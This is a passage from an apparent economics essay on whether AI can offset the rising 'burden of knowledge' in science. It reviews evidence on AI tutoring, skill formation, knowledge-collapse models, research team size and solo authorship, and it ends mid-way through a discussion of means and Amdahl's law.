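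*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* notes that critics have also challenged these alternative explanations, and the case studies by Bloom and colleagues give one good reason to doubt them. Poor markets could explain why a better seed does not reach the fields, but they don't easily explain why it takes 18 times the effort to double the number of transistors on a chip, because the chip counts as progress as soon as a manufacturer can make it. Markets are therefore a plausible explanation for much of the economy-wide slowdown but a weak one for the slowdown in chips.

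### The dispute over disruptiveness

A separate argument is that research has become less "disruptive", which Park, Leahey and Funk reported for papers and patents in *Nature* in 2023. They count a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the older work it drew on, as though it had replaced that work. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk co-wrote that paper, so the list comes from one side of the dispute, but it includes studies that compared the text of patents or the features of cars rather than citations.

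Holst and colleagues argue that the decline in disruptiveness is an artefact of papers for which the databases list no references. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains in the critics' own data. Petersen and colleagues blame the growing number of citations per paper, which would lower the average disruptiveness score by itself. According to *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, their reanalysis suggested that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015. The dispute does little to settle how much the burden of knowledge matters. A study of 41 million papers found that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable for six decades while their share fell. Besides the burden of knowledge, researchers have proposed team size, peer review and the dominance of established scientists as causes.

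### What offsetting the burden could gain

None of these studies measures the burden's share of the decline, but team size allows a rough guess. Teams on American patents grew by about 17% a decade in Benjamin Jones's data. If each inventor took part in as many patents a year as before, patents per inventor would have fallen by about 1.6% a year. That is 30% of the long-run decline in research productivity of 5.3% a year, or 60% of the slower decline between the 1980s and the 2000s. The guess could be too high, since teams grow for other reasons and inventors may have joined more projects, as the findings of Fort and colleagues suggest. It could also be too low, because it leaves out inventors' later starts and any loss of inventiveness from narrow expertise. Half of the decline is only a convenient working figure.

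As an illustration, suppose research productivity halves every 13 years, so that after ten years it is down to 59% of its starting level. If AI immediately stopped the whole decline, research productivity after ten years would be 1.7 times as high as it would otherwise have been. If the burden causes half of the annual decline and AI offsets exactly that half, it would be 1.3 times as high.

| Share of the decline that AI stops | Gain after 10 years, halving every 13 years | Gain after 10 years, halving every 17 years | Extra progress over the whole decade |
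|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.7 times | 1.5 times | 32% |
| Half | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 15% |
| A third | 1.2 times | 1.1 times | 9% |

The last column uses the 13-year figure and assumes that research effort would otherwise grow just fast enough to keep progress steady. Its values are smaller than those in the second column because the gain builds up gradually. If all growth came from research and markets passed on the whole gain, the middle row would mean that an economy growing at 2% a year would instead be growing at about 2.6% at the end of the decade.

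Faster progress would also use up the easier ideas sooner. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each 1% of progress in the whole economy has lowered research productivity by about 3.4%, compared with 0.2% for chips. Chip research got harder so quickly because firms did so much of it, and a large amount of research by AI could have the same effect in other fields. If half of this effect remained after AI had offset the burden, the gain after ten years would be about 1.26 times instead of 1.3.

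Reversing the burden would raise research productivity more than offsetting it would. If the burden caused half the annual rate of decline that produced the 41-fold fall since the 1930s, undoing all of it would raise research productivity about sixfold. But an assistant would have to make today's frontier as easy to reach as the frontier of the 1930s was, and Jones's evidence gives no reason to expect this from better access to knowledge alone.

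An AI system that only spread existing knowledge to human researchers would therefore bring a modest but worthwhile gain over ten years, well short of the tenfold speed-up that Amodei expects in biology. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do much of the research itself.

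## Whether AI shortens the time needed to become a researcher

Scientists and inventors now begin independent work later than their predecessors, partly because they have more to learn first. AI could let them start earlier by teaching the same material faster. It could also make some of the material unnecessary to learn, if an assistant supplies it when needed. These effects need different tests, because an exam taken without AI can measure faster learning, but someone who has skipped material may fail that exam and still get more done with the assistant.

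### Learning the same material faster

The largest gains come from an undergraduate physics course at Harvard. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor with well-designed classes in which students worked through problems. An earlier version, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, describes 194 students in two groups, each of which had one lesson with the tutor and one in class. Shimabukuro (2025) puts the tutor's advantage at between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations (SD), enough to move an average student to between the 77th and 90th percentile. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class. But the study covered only two lessons, and the researchers had tailored the tutor to them.

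The gains are smaller over whole courses. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes in applied science and technology. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that set practice problems or reply with questions, and the researchers randomly chose which classes would use them immediately and which a term later. In exams without AI, scores rose by 0.26 SD when averaged by class and 0.32 SD when averaged by student. Li and colleagues compare this with an average gain of 0.47 SD from active learning in university science. Some of the improvement may have come from the attention instructors gave to redesigning their courses, which the trial cannot separate from the effect of the AI.

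AI tutoring looks even better when price is considered. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 people on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. Between two tests, participants spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or watching unrelated videos. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points compared with the videos, or one and a half to two more correct answers out of 27. Human tutoring had about the same effect, although the study could not establish this for the verbal questions alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost about 7 cents a session, while a human tutor typically charges $75 an hour.

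An AI tutor does little for students who don't use it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo, the education charity Khan Academy's AI tutor, for two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as with Khan Academy practice without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days. Doctoral students are presumably more motivated, since they have chosen their subject.

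Practising with a chatbot can reduce learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary chat version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse when they later worked on their own. A second version, which gave hints instead of solutions, raised practice scores by 127%, but students who used it later did only about as well on their own as those who had practised without AI.

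*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) pooled 14 experiments by other researchers and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. That is a respectable result for education, but none of the trials described here taught anyone the recent results of a research field, where good explanations are scarce and a tutor is more likely to be wrong.

They also did not measure how much sooner anyone finished a degree. If the Harvard saving of 11 minutes in 60 applied to six years of coursework, from the first undergraduate term to the end of the taught part of a doctorate, students would finish that coursework about 13 months earlier. If they used the time to read more instead, they could absorb 22% more, but a literature growing at 5.5% a year would cancel that gain in under four years.

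In Jones's model, education takes a fixed share of lifetime income, so if learning became cheaper, people would learn more rather than start research earlier. If someone who masters half the circle of knowledge, and can carry out half of all ideas alone, learned 22% faster, both shares would rise to 61%.

### Doing without the learning

Programmers often have to use unfamiliar tools, so they are good subjects for testing what happens when people skip learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for those who had used the assistant and 67% for the others.

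The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without the assistant had run into more errors and had to fix them. The assistant also did not save a significant amount of time. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing their questions.

Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. The four who let it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. The seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average without AI. These groups are very small, and better programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts.

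Contractor and Reyes saw a similar split in their own experiment. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who had been free to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher than the rest on a test taken without AI straight afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 SD ahead, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The few who had AI write for them handed in better essays than students without AI, but their essays were no longer better when they wrote unaided a week later.

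The two experiments may have found different average effects because their participants had different instructions. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, while Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as they could. A researcher who needs an unfamiliar method before a deadline is more like the programmers.

A low quiz score matters less if the assistant is always available. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described doing work they previously couldn't do. These are self-reports, but they fit the idea that an assistant can replace some learning. Choudhuri adds that AI can supply a skill faster than it can reliably judge its own work, so the developer has to judge it. That includes finding errors, which is where Shen and Tamkin's participants lost the most.

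Skipping the learning is therefore safest where mistakes are easy to see. A programmer who hasn't read a package's manual soon finds out whether the code runs, but a biologist who never studied the statistics behind an analysis may publish a wrong result without noticing.

### Skills learned by hand

Much of what laboratory scientists know is tacit, meaning they learned it by watching and doing and cannot fully put it into words. A system trained mainly on text would presumably help least with this kind of skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted molecular-biology tasks in a laboratory, either with AI models or with only the internet. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%).

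So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the other group. None of these differences was statistically significant.

A co-author wrote in reflections published by the research organisation METR (2026) that the result surprised most experts, since AI models had already outscored biologists on written questions about laboratory problems. Some participants used the tools poorly, and 40% never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. Today's models are much stronger than those of mid-2025, so the trial is a poor guide to what they could do. It is still good evidence that models with high scores on written questions don't necessarily help people do laboratory work.

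Software can coach a manual skill if it can measure the movements involved. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (Shah, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed three trials in which 281 medical students practised simulated operations with either automated feedback on their technique or instruction from human experts. It found no clear difference overall, but one trial favoured the software, another favoured the experts and the third favoured neither. Most laboratory work lacks the sensors and standard exercises of a surgical simulator, so this kind of coaching would be harder to provide in a laboratory.

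### Whether shared knowledge could run down

Skipping the learning may also do harm that no individual notices. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built a model in which good decisions require both general knowledge that a whole community shares, such as how diseases work, and specific knowledge of the case at hand, such as one patient's symptoms. Each kind makes the other more useful.

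*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) illustrates the mechanism with a doctor working through a difficult diagnosis. The effort helps the patient and also adds a little to the profession's knowledge. The doctor makes all the effort but receives only the private benefit. If an AI agent gives accurate advice about the patient, the doctor has less reason to make the effort, and the profession loses the knowledge it would have produced.

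Kallel and El Louadi simplify the model's dynamics to

next year's general knowledge = (1 − δ) × this year's general knowledge + λ × effort

where δ is the share of general knowledge that goes out of date each year and λ is how much a unit of effort adds. Suppose δ and λ are both 0.1. If effort is 1, general knowledge stays at 1. If AI halves effort and nothing else changes, general knowledge drifts down towards 0.5.

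In the model, however, people with less general knowledge get less out of studying a particular case, so they reduce their effort again, and general knowledge falls further. If they respond strongly enough, general knowledge falls to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Once the AI's advice is accurate enough, collapse becomes the only long-run outcome. People may therefore be better off with moderately accurate advice than with very accurate advice, and Acemoglu and colleagues consider limiting the AI's accuracy on purpose.

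Total collapse depends on people cutting their effort sharply when AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi object that Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the size of this cut. People may also put the effort they save on one task into another that adds to shared knowledge. The best sign that people are cutting their effort comes from Stack Overflow, a public forum where programmers answer each other's questions. The number of questions there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. But programmers may have been doing the same reasoning in private chats, where researchers cannot count it.

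The basic model also assumes that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI generate some new knowledge without people, and general knowledge then falls to a low level instead of zero. The original assumption looks much weaker now that AI has helped prove major theorems, although a proof that nobody understands does not yet add much to what people know.

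Robbins's *Your LLM needs a grandmother* objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Each cohort makes its choice and leaves, so no older people remain to pass on what they know. Real professions have older members, which should at least slow a collapse.

Research also differs from the model in ways that make collapse less likely. A doctorate requires people to learn, and MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains that AI erodes shared knowledge but does not eliminate it where training is mandatory. Scientists also build their careers on publishing, so their additions to shared knowledge are more than a by-product. The model better fits contributions that bring little credit, such as answering a stranger's question or recording why an experiment failed.

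### Who will judge the output

Even if shared knowledge survives, laboratories could run short of people who can tell good AI output from bad. Junior researchers develop this judgment partly by cleaning data, running first analyses and correcting their own mistakes, tasks that laboratories may now prefer to give to AI. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a model by Ide (2025) in which firms that automate entry-level work can harm long-run growth because novices no longer pick up tacit knowledge from experts.

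Some evidence suggests that AI teaches experienced people more than beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues (2026) on patent lawyers who worked with an AI drafting assistant. Senior lawyers who had used the assistant later did better on unaided work, but junior lawyers did not. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the assistant's drafts. If so, trainees would benefit from mastering the basics before relying on AI.

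A shortage of judgment would develop slowly. If careers last 34 years and researchers' ages are evenly spread, about 3% retire each year, so roughly 70% of today's independent researchers would still be working in ten years. A field could neglect training its junior researchers for a decade before it noticed the shortage, and would then need years to train replacements. AI might learn to check its own work reliably before then, but if it didn't, a field that had counted on this would have few people able to do the checking.

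*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence does not prove AI is eroding learning at scale. Controlled trials can measure learning but involve relatively few people, while records of everyday AI use cover many people but don't show what they learned. In the meantime, teachers can protect students' judgment by making them do some of the work, though this uses up some of the time AI could save. Most instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer.

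### What an earlier start would be worth

Scientists who use AI tend to lead projects earlier, though this may be because ambitious people adopt it sooner. If researchers currently begin independent work at 31 and retire at 65, starting at 26 would lengthen their careers from 34 years to 39, or by about 15%. The gain is smaller if trainees already contribute to research, as most doctoral students do. The last column of this illustrative table assumes that trainees are half as productive as independent researchers.

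| Start of independent work | Career length | Gain if trainees produce nothing | Gain if trainees are half as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 34 years | none | none |
| 29 | 36 years | 6% | 3% |
| 26 | 39 years | 15% | 7% |
| 23 | 42 years | 24% | 11% |

Starting at 23 would return researchers to Jones's estimate for the beginning of the twentieth century.

The gain would arrive only as new cohorts entered research. Suppose AI helps everyone who begins graduate study at 22 from now on, so that they are ready at 26 instead of 31. The number of independent researchers stays the same for four years. Over the next five, these researchers enter alongside older trainees who are finishing at 31, and the number grows by about 3% of its original level each year, reaching the full 15% gain after nine years. If the faster learning had to begin at 12, the full gain would take ten years longer.

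This also assumes that there are posts for the newcomers. During those five years, twice as many people as usual would be looking for posts. If the number of posts stayed fixed, many would spend the years they had saved in temporary jobs.

Even if there were enough jobs for them, 15% more researchers would make up for only about two and a half years of decline if research productivity kept falling by 5.3% a year. To keep offsetting the decline through earlier starts alone, each new generation of researchers would have to start their careers younger than the last.

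## Whether AI lets researchers do without specialist colleagues

Researchers who cannot learn everything a project requires usually find a colleague who knows the rest. If AI could replace that colleague, narrow training would limit researchers less, even if they started their careers no earlier. But smaller teams alone would not show that AI is offsetting the burden of knowledge, because in Jones's model growth speeds up only if researchers also have more or better ideas.

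### Tasks that open and tasks that close

Agrawal and colleagues say that AI "opens" a task when it reduces the need for narrow technical skill, so that people with general analytical ability can do the task. AI "closes" a task when only people with deep expertise can use the AI well, which raises the skill needed to take part. Data analysis in the social sciences may be opening, because AI tools make it easier for people without much statistical training. Theoretical physics may be closing, because AI may mostly help people who can already frame a good hypothesis.

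In the microprocessor project, Hoff and Mazor could have built their chip without Faggin if an AI system had enabled people without chip-design expertise to do that work. A system that only helped experienced chip designers would have made Faggin faster, but Hoff and Mazor would still have needed him.

When AI opens one task to more researchers, it can also create a shortage of people for another. In materials science, Agrawal and colleagues expect AI to draw people into design and leave too few for synthesis. They also cite a study by Cavalli, who found that specialist laboratories responded to AlphaFold by hiring more biologists to check and interpret its predictions.

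The Kinect is an earlier case of a cheap tool opening a specialist task to non-specialists. Microsoft began selling it in 2010 as a motion-sensing camera for video games, and researchers soon adopted it as a motion sensor. In a 2017 paper, Teodoridis, a co-author of the study of Soviet mathematics, examined how this affected research teams. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) cites that paper as evidence that cheaper research technology can replace specialists in a team. However, the Kinect replaced expertise in one technique, while a language model offers some help with nearly every task that researchers do at a desk.

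AI has so far done little to help researchers take on many tasks away from the desk. *Beyond the Desk* (Hou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 scientists who work in laboratories or in the field. Some do work where the consequences of an AI error would be too serious, such as surgery to implant sensors in rodents' brains. Others find it hard to use AI where they work, such as at a clean-room bench full of delicate equipment. The scientists also doubted that AI could match the judgment of someone like the roboticist who had to improvise materials to get a rig working at a remote volcano. Twelve interviews cannot show how common these obstacles are, but better language models alone would not remove all of them.

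### An experiment with AI as a teammate

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of AI as a substitute for a colleague, a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work on real product-development problems either alone or in a pair with one member from research and one from the commercial side, and either with or without AI.

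People who worked alone with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. Without AI, research staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff tended to suggest commercial ones. With AI, both groups produced more balanced proposals, so AI seems to have supplied some of the knowledge that a colleague from the other group would have brought.

Because the researchers assigned AI at random, the result cannot be due to better employees choosing to use it. But participants only had to write a proposal, and nobody made the product to see whether it worked. A commercial manager also needs less specialist knowledge to write a sensible proposal than Hoff would have needed to lay out a chip.

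### More papers with one author

If AI were replacing colleagues, we would expect more researchers to publish alone, and the share of papers with one author has recently risen. *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers* (Alsudais, 2026) tracks this share on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. It fell from 20.6% in 2015 to 10.9% in 2024, then rose to 17.0% by the third quarter of 2026, compared with 11.1% a year earlier. The share rose in all eight of the site's subject categories in 2025, so the increase isn't only due to faster growth in fields with many solo authors.

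In the first quarter of 2026, the number of solo papers was 44% higher than a year earlier, but the number of team papers also rose 17%, after rising 12% the year before. This looks more like researchers writing extra solo papers than like teams breaking up. A few people who each post many papers could also explain part of the rise in solo papers, because Alsudais counted papers rather than researchers. Since October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions a month, which may lower the solo share again regardless of AI's effect.

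In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) used OpenAlex, a much larger database of research publications, and also looked at individual authors. After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, the long decline in solo authorship slowed or reversed in 23 of 26 fields, though the solo-authored share began to rise in only 11. Chemistry and physics, where people often need each other to run experiments, showed almost no change. The change also appeared among established researchers who had never published alone, so an influx of newcomers does not explain it.

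The new solo papers do not suggest that AI is widening researchers' expertise. Matsui compared the text of papers written after 2022 with the same authors' earlier joint papers. People who wrote alone had moved no further from their old subjects than people who wrote with others, and their papers covered a range about 23% narrower. Solo papers as a whole also shifted slightly towards computational topics. Matsui interprets this to mean that researchers now do alone part of what they used to do with colleagues, while AI handles the coding, data and statistics. If so, AI is replacing the kind of help that matters little for growth in Jones's model.

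The timing makes the role of AI less certain. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, but the share of arXiv papers with one author was still falling in 2024, even though papers appear there soon after they are finished. Alsudais also found, using OpenAlex, that the single-author share of journal articles fell in 2024. The later turning point would fit an effect from the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026, but it fits poorly with an effect that began with ChatGPT's release.

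Some of the co-authors whom AI replaces may not have been specialists. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 144,930 team-written papers in PLOS and Nature journals. Papers whose wording showed stronger signs of AI tended to come from smaller teams whose members were earlier in their careers, although the link with team size was less certain in the Nature journals. The paper also cites a study that found that non-native English speakers wrote in smaller teams after ChatGPT's release. If AI replaces a co-author who mainly corrected the English, it lowers a language barrier but doesn't reduce the burden of knowledge.

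### Larger teams in funding proposals

Evidence from funding proposals suggests that AI does not reduce researchers' need for colleagues. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied successful and unsuccessful proposals to a large international funding agency. Projects that used AI had larger teams, took on a broader set of tasks and devoted more of their resources to people. Their scientific results were only modestly better, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects.

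This need not conflict with the rise in solo papers, because a proposal can use AI differently from a solo paper. A team that plans to train a model on medical scans needs both a machine learning specialist and doctors who can read the scans, while a researcher who asks a chatbot to fix code may need one fewer colleague. Large, ambitious projects may also be more likely to include AI, in which case AI would not be the reason for their size.

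### Wider fields and narrower roles

Even if teams stay the same size, AI could help their members work further from their own training. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, most of them in biomedicine. In 2025, 35.5% published in at least one field new to them, compared with 30.4% in 2022. If the trend before 2023 had continued, the figure would have been about 29%.

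Zheng and colleagues also measured the distance between each paper's references and those in the same author's papers from the previous three years. The average distance fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025. Most of the increase came from scientists with long careers, while the average for junior scientists barely changed. They suggest that established scientists have the security and resources to try something new, whereas junior scientists need to build a recognisable specialty. If so, a lack of knowledge is only one of the things that keep people in their field, and an AI assistant cannot remove the others.

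A scientist can also publish in a new field without becoming an expert in it. If a biologist co-writes a paper that the database classes as engineering, the biologist counts as having entered a new field, even if engineers did all the engineering. In 2025 the scientists' collaborators came from 5.2 fields on average, compared with the 4.4 expected from the earlier trend. Many scientists may therefore have widened their range by working with more kinds of specialists rather than doing without them.

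One finding does suggest that some scientists may be using AI for work that would once have required a collaborator. Among scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI writing, the variety of fields they published in was less closely tied to the variety of their collaborators' fields, and this link weakened further after 2022.

The division of work inside teams has changed as well. Bianchini and Coroama studied 117,211 papers published in the journal PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025, using the statements that list what each author did. They grouped the contributions into six activities: having ideas, handling data and code, carrying out the research, writing, coordinating, and providing funds and resources. By 2025, the share of a team credited with ideas was 2.6 percentage points lower than in 2022, and the share credited with writing was 2.7 points lower. For teams of ten, that is roughly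 one fewer person credited with ideas for every four papers. The average author also took part in 0.08 fewer of the six activities.

These changes occurred mainly in new teams. Teams whose exact members had published together before showed little sign of reorganising, presumably because they had already settled who does what. But new teams wrote nearly 90% of the papers, so established teams can't hold back the overall trend for long.

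The changes are small and partly a return to earlier levels. Authors took part in an average of 3.22 activities in 2018–2019 and 3.21 in 2024–2025. The average rose until 2022 and then fell, so roles are narrower than they were in 2022 but about as broad as before the pandemic. Zheng and colleagues also found narrower roles, but 94% of their contribution statements came from PLOS journals. The two studies must share many papers, so their agreement adds little confidence.

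A researcher can work in more fields while doing a narrower role, because a field is the subject of a paper and a role is what someone does on it. For example, a statistician who used to analyse the data and help write the text for two cancer papers a year might now analyse the data for three papers, on cancer, nutrition and air pollution, and leave all the writing to others.

Bianchini and Coroama suggest how AI could cause the narrowing. A team adds a person to a task as long as that person's contribution is worth more than the trouble of coordinating with them. For example, a team would include a third person who adds 10 units of value to the writing if meetings and revisions with them took away only 6. If AI helps the first two write so well that a third would add only 5 units, the team leaves the third out. AI can also explain the analysis to whoever writes the paper, so the analyst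 no longer has to stay involved just to answer questions. As a result, researchers do fewer kinds of work, even though AI makes them able to do more.

If this explanation is right, AI makes specialisation easier to manage, but researchers still need specialists. A statistician can work in more fields, but each paper still needs someone who understands its subject, such as cancer, nutrition or air pollution.

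### How much of this is due to AI

ChatGPT became available to nearly everyone at once, so studies of its effects lack a comparable group that went without it. Comparing the years before and after its release mixes its effects with those of the end of the pandemic, the spread of remote collaboration and changes in funding. Bianchini and Coroama argue that no other event fits the size and timing of what they found, but a return to pre-pandemic habits could explain at least part of it.

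To get around this problem, Zheng and colleagues compared scientists according to how much their writing resembled AI text. They put 244,062 scientists in a high group and 211,911 in a low one, and matched them by career stage, field, country group and number of publications. Before 2023, the high group already worked in more fields and entered new ones more often, and the gap then widened. AI may have encouraged these scientists to explore more, but the gap might have widened without it.

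The writing signal is also a crude measure of AI use, because a scientist who relies on AI for code but not for writing would look like a non-user. Scientists who use AI for writing do seem more likely to use it for other research tasks, by a factor of 2.2 to 5.6 in a survey of 816 scientists that Zheng and colleagues cite. Bianchini and Coroama tried two programs for detecting AI text and abandoned both, partly because the programs flagged papers written before AI text generators existed.

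A better test would resemble the study of Soviet mathematics, in which some subfields received much more new knowledge than others. For example, if some universities had got a powerful AI research assistant earlier than others for arbitrary reasons, economists could compare their teams with those at universities that got it later.

### A model in which teams grow before they shrink

AI might also enlarge teams at one stage and shrink them at a later one. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, models a laboratory whose leader has a fixed amount of judgment and directs others who carry out the work. AI does a share s of their tasks at a lower cost. This has two effects. The work becomes cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more of it, and people do a smaller part of whatever the laboratory takes on. The number of team members, relative to the number before AI, is

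members = (1 − s) / (1 − (1 − r)s)^(1/(1 − β))

where r is the cost of an AI task as a fraction of the cost of a human one, and β, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to more work under the same leader. The numerator is the share of tasks left for people. The denominator shrinks as the work gets cheaper, which enlarges the laboratory. Fourie's benchmark values are 0.1 for r and 0.6 for β, and they give the following results.

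| Share of tasks AI does | Cost per unit of work | Amount of work | Team members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 0.28 | 24 times | 4.8 times |
| 93% | 0.16 | 93 times | 6.5 times |
| 99% | 0.11 | 255 times | 2.5 times |
| 100% | 0.10 | 316 times | none |

A leader with four team members would thus have 26 by the time AI did about 93% of the tasks. After that the team would shrink, and the leader would work alone only once AI did everything else. As long as people must do more than about 7% of the tasks, as they surely must in most laboratory sciences for now, the team only grows.

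The growth phase depends heavily on money. At the peak, the laboratory would spend about 15 times as much on carrying out its research as before. A company might do that if the research were profitable enough, but a university laboratory with a fixed grant could not. With the same costs and a fixed budget, the team would shrink from the start. It would be about 9% smaller when AI did half the tasks and 29% smaller when AI did 80% of them.

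Fourie looked for the growth phase in 36,186 preprints from 2,279 laboratory leaders and did not find it. He scored how much physical work each leader's research involved. If AI had begun to enlarge teams, the number of authors should have grown faster where research was less physical, but there was no detectable difference through December 2025. The estimate pointed in the opposite direction from the prediction (0.19, with a standard error of 0.26), but it is too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect either way.

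His explanation is that the data end too early. In a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, only 20% regularly used coding agents, and the surge in use had begun in late December 2025. New teams also need time to produce papers. This explanation is reasonable, but it means the result does not yet support the model.

Fourie makes a testable prediction about when research teams will stop growing. He starts from METR's estimates of the length of software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete half the time, and assumes that this ability carries over to research tasks that can be done on a computer. On that basis, 2027 would be the last year in which teams grow in algebra and number theory and in theoretical computer science, the two fields in his sample with no physical work. Allowing for slow adoption moves the date to 2028, with a 90%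 range from 2027 to 2029. If researchers never hand over more than some limit between 80% and 100% of the tasks AI could do, the chance that team size peaks at all falls to about a half.

The test will use papers up to the end of 2029. Researchers would first have to establish that AI had passed the required share of tasks, then check whether the number of authors per paper had peaked. If it had not, that would count against the model and Fourie's other assumptions together, so a defender of the model could still blame one of those assumptions.

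Early evidence does not fit the prediction especially well. Under that prediction, mathematics teams should still be growing, but Alsudais found that the share of solo papers in mathematics rose by 1.2 percentage points in 2025 and by another 1.6 points in early 2026. The average team could still grow while more people publish alone. A laboratory could also grow by running more projects with the same number of authors on each, so authors per paper is a poor test of a model about laboratory size.

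In the model's final stage, one experienced person directs machines that have replaced the junior researchers. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, roughly estimated how much losing junior work could slow growth across an economy. If AI took over 30% of entry-level tasks, annual growth in output per person would fall by about 0.35 percentage points. Output would be around 7% higher than otherwise after ten years but almost 20% lower after a century. The calculation illustrates a danger and is not a forecast, because Ide deliberately left out new kinds of junior work and any boost that AI gives to innovation.

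### Whether the pivot penalty has flattened

The pivot penalty is how much worse papers do when researchers move far from their earlier work than when they stay close to it. If AI can supply the knowledge that newcomers to a field lack, this penalty should shrink. That makes it a better measure of whether researchers can do good work outside their specialty than the number of authors on a paper, which can only show whether they work with fewer people.

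The main estimates by Hill and colleagues use papers published up to 2015, long before ChatGPT. Zheng and colleagues measured how far scientists have moved since then, but not how their papers fared. To combine the two, researchers could estimate how steeply a paper's chance of being among the most cited in its field falls as its authors move further from their previous work, and compare papers published before and after the new tools arrived. If the chance falls less steeply for the later papers, and least steeply for scientists who use AI most, that would be good evidence that AI is offsetting the burden of knowledge.

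The comparison could be misleading if AI changes which researchers move to a new field. Suppose 100 researchers would have moved anyway, and AI raises their chance of writing a highly cited paper from 4% to 5%. Another 100 move only because of AI, and their chance is 2%. The average among movers falls from 4% to 3.5%, so the penalty appears to have grown even though AI helped everyone who would have moved without it. The penalty could also appear to shrink even if newcomers know no more than before, because many scientists are moving into research that uses AI, and their papers may attract extra citations if the subject is popular.

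Researchers could reduce both problems by comparing the same person's moves before and after adopting AI, and by leaving out papers about AI. Papers take several years to collect most of their citations, so reliable estimates for papers from 2025, when solo authorship began to recover on arXiv, are unlikely before about 2028.

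## How faster tasks translate into faster progress

Research would speed up greatly only if AI did many research tasks itself. The effect of faster tasks on overall progress depends on how the tasks combine, which economists describe with different kinds of average.

### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

Suppose a project has two equally important tasks, analysing data and running experiments, and a laboratory's productivity is 1 at both. AI then raises its productivity at analysis but not at experiments. The arithmetic mean of the two productivities is half their sum, the geometric mean is the square root of their product, and the harmonic mean is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. With productivities of 1 and 4, the harmonic mean is 2 / (1 + 1/4), or 1.6.

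| Productivity in analysis | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

The harmonic mean suits work whose steps follow one another. If the analysis and the experiments each take six months, even instant analysis only cuts the project from twelve months to six, so faster analysis can at most double the project's speed. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, which gives the speed of a whole system as a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts.

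All three means belong to one family:

mean = (average of each value raised to the power θ)^(1/θ)

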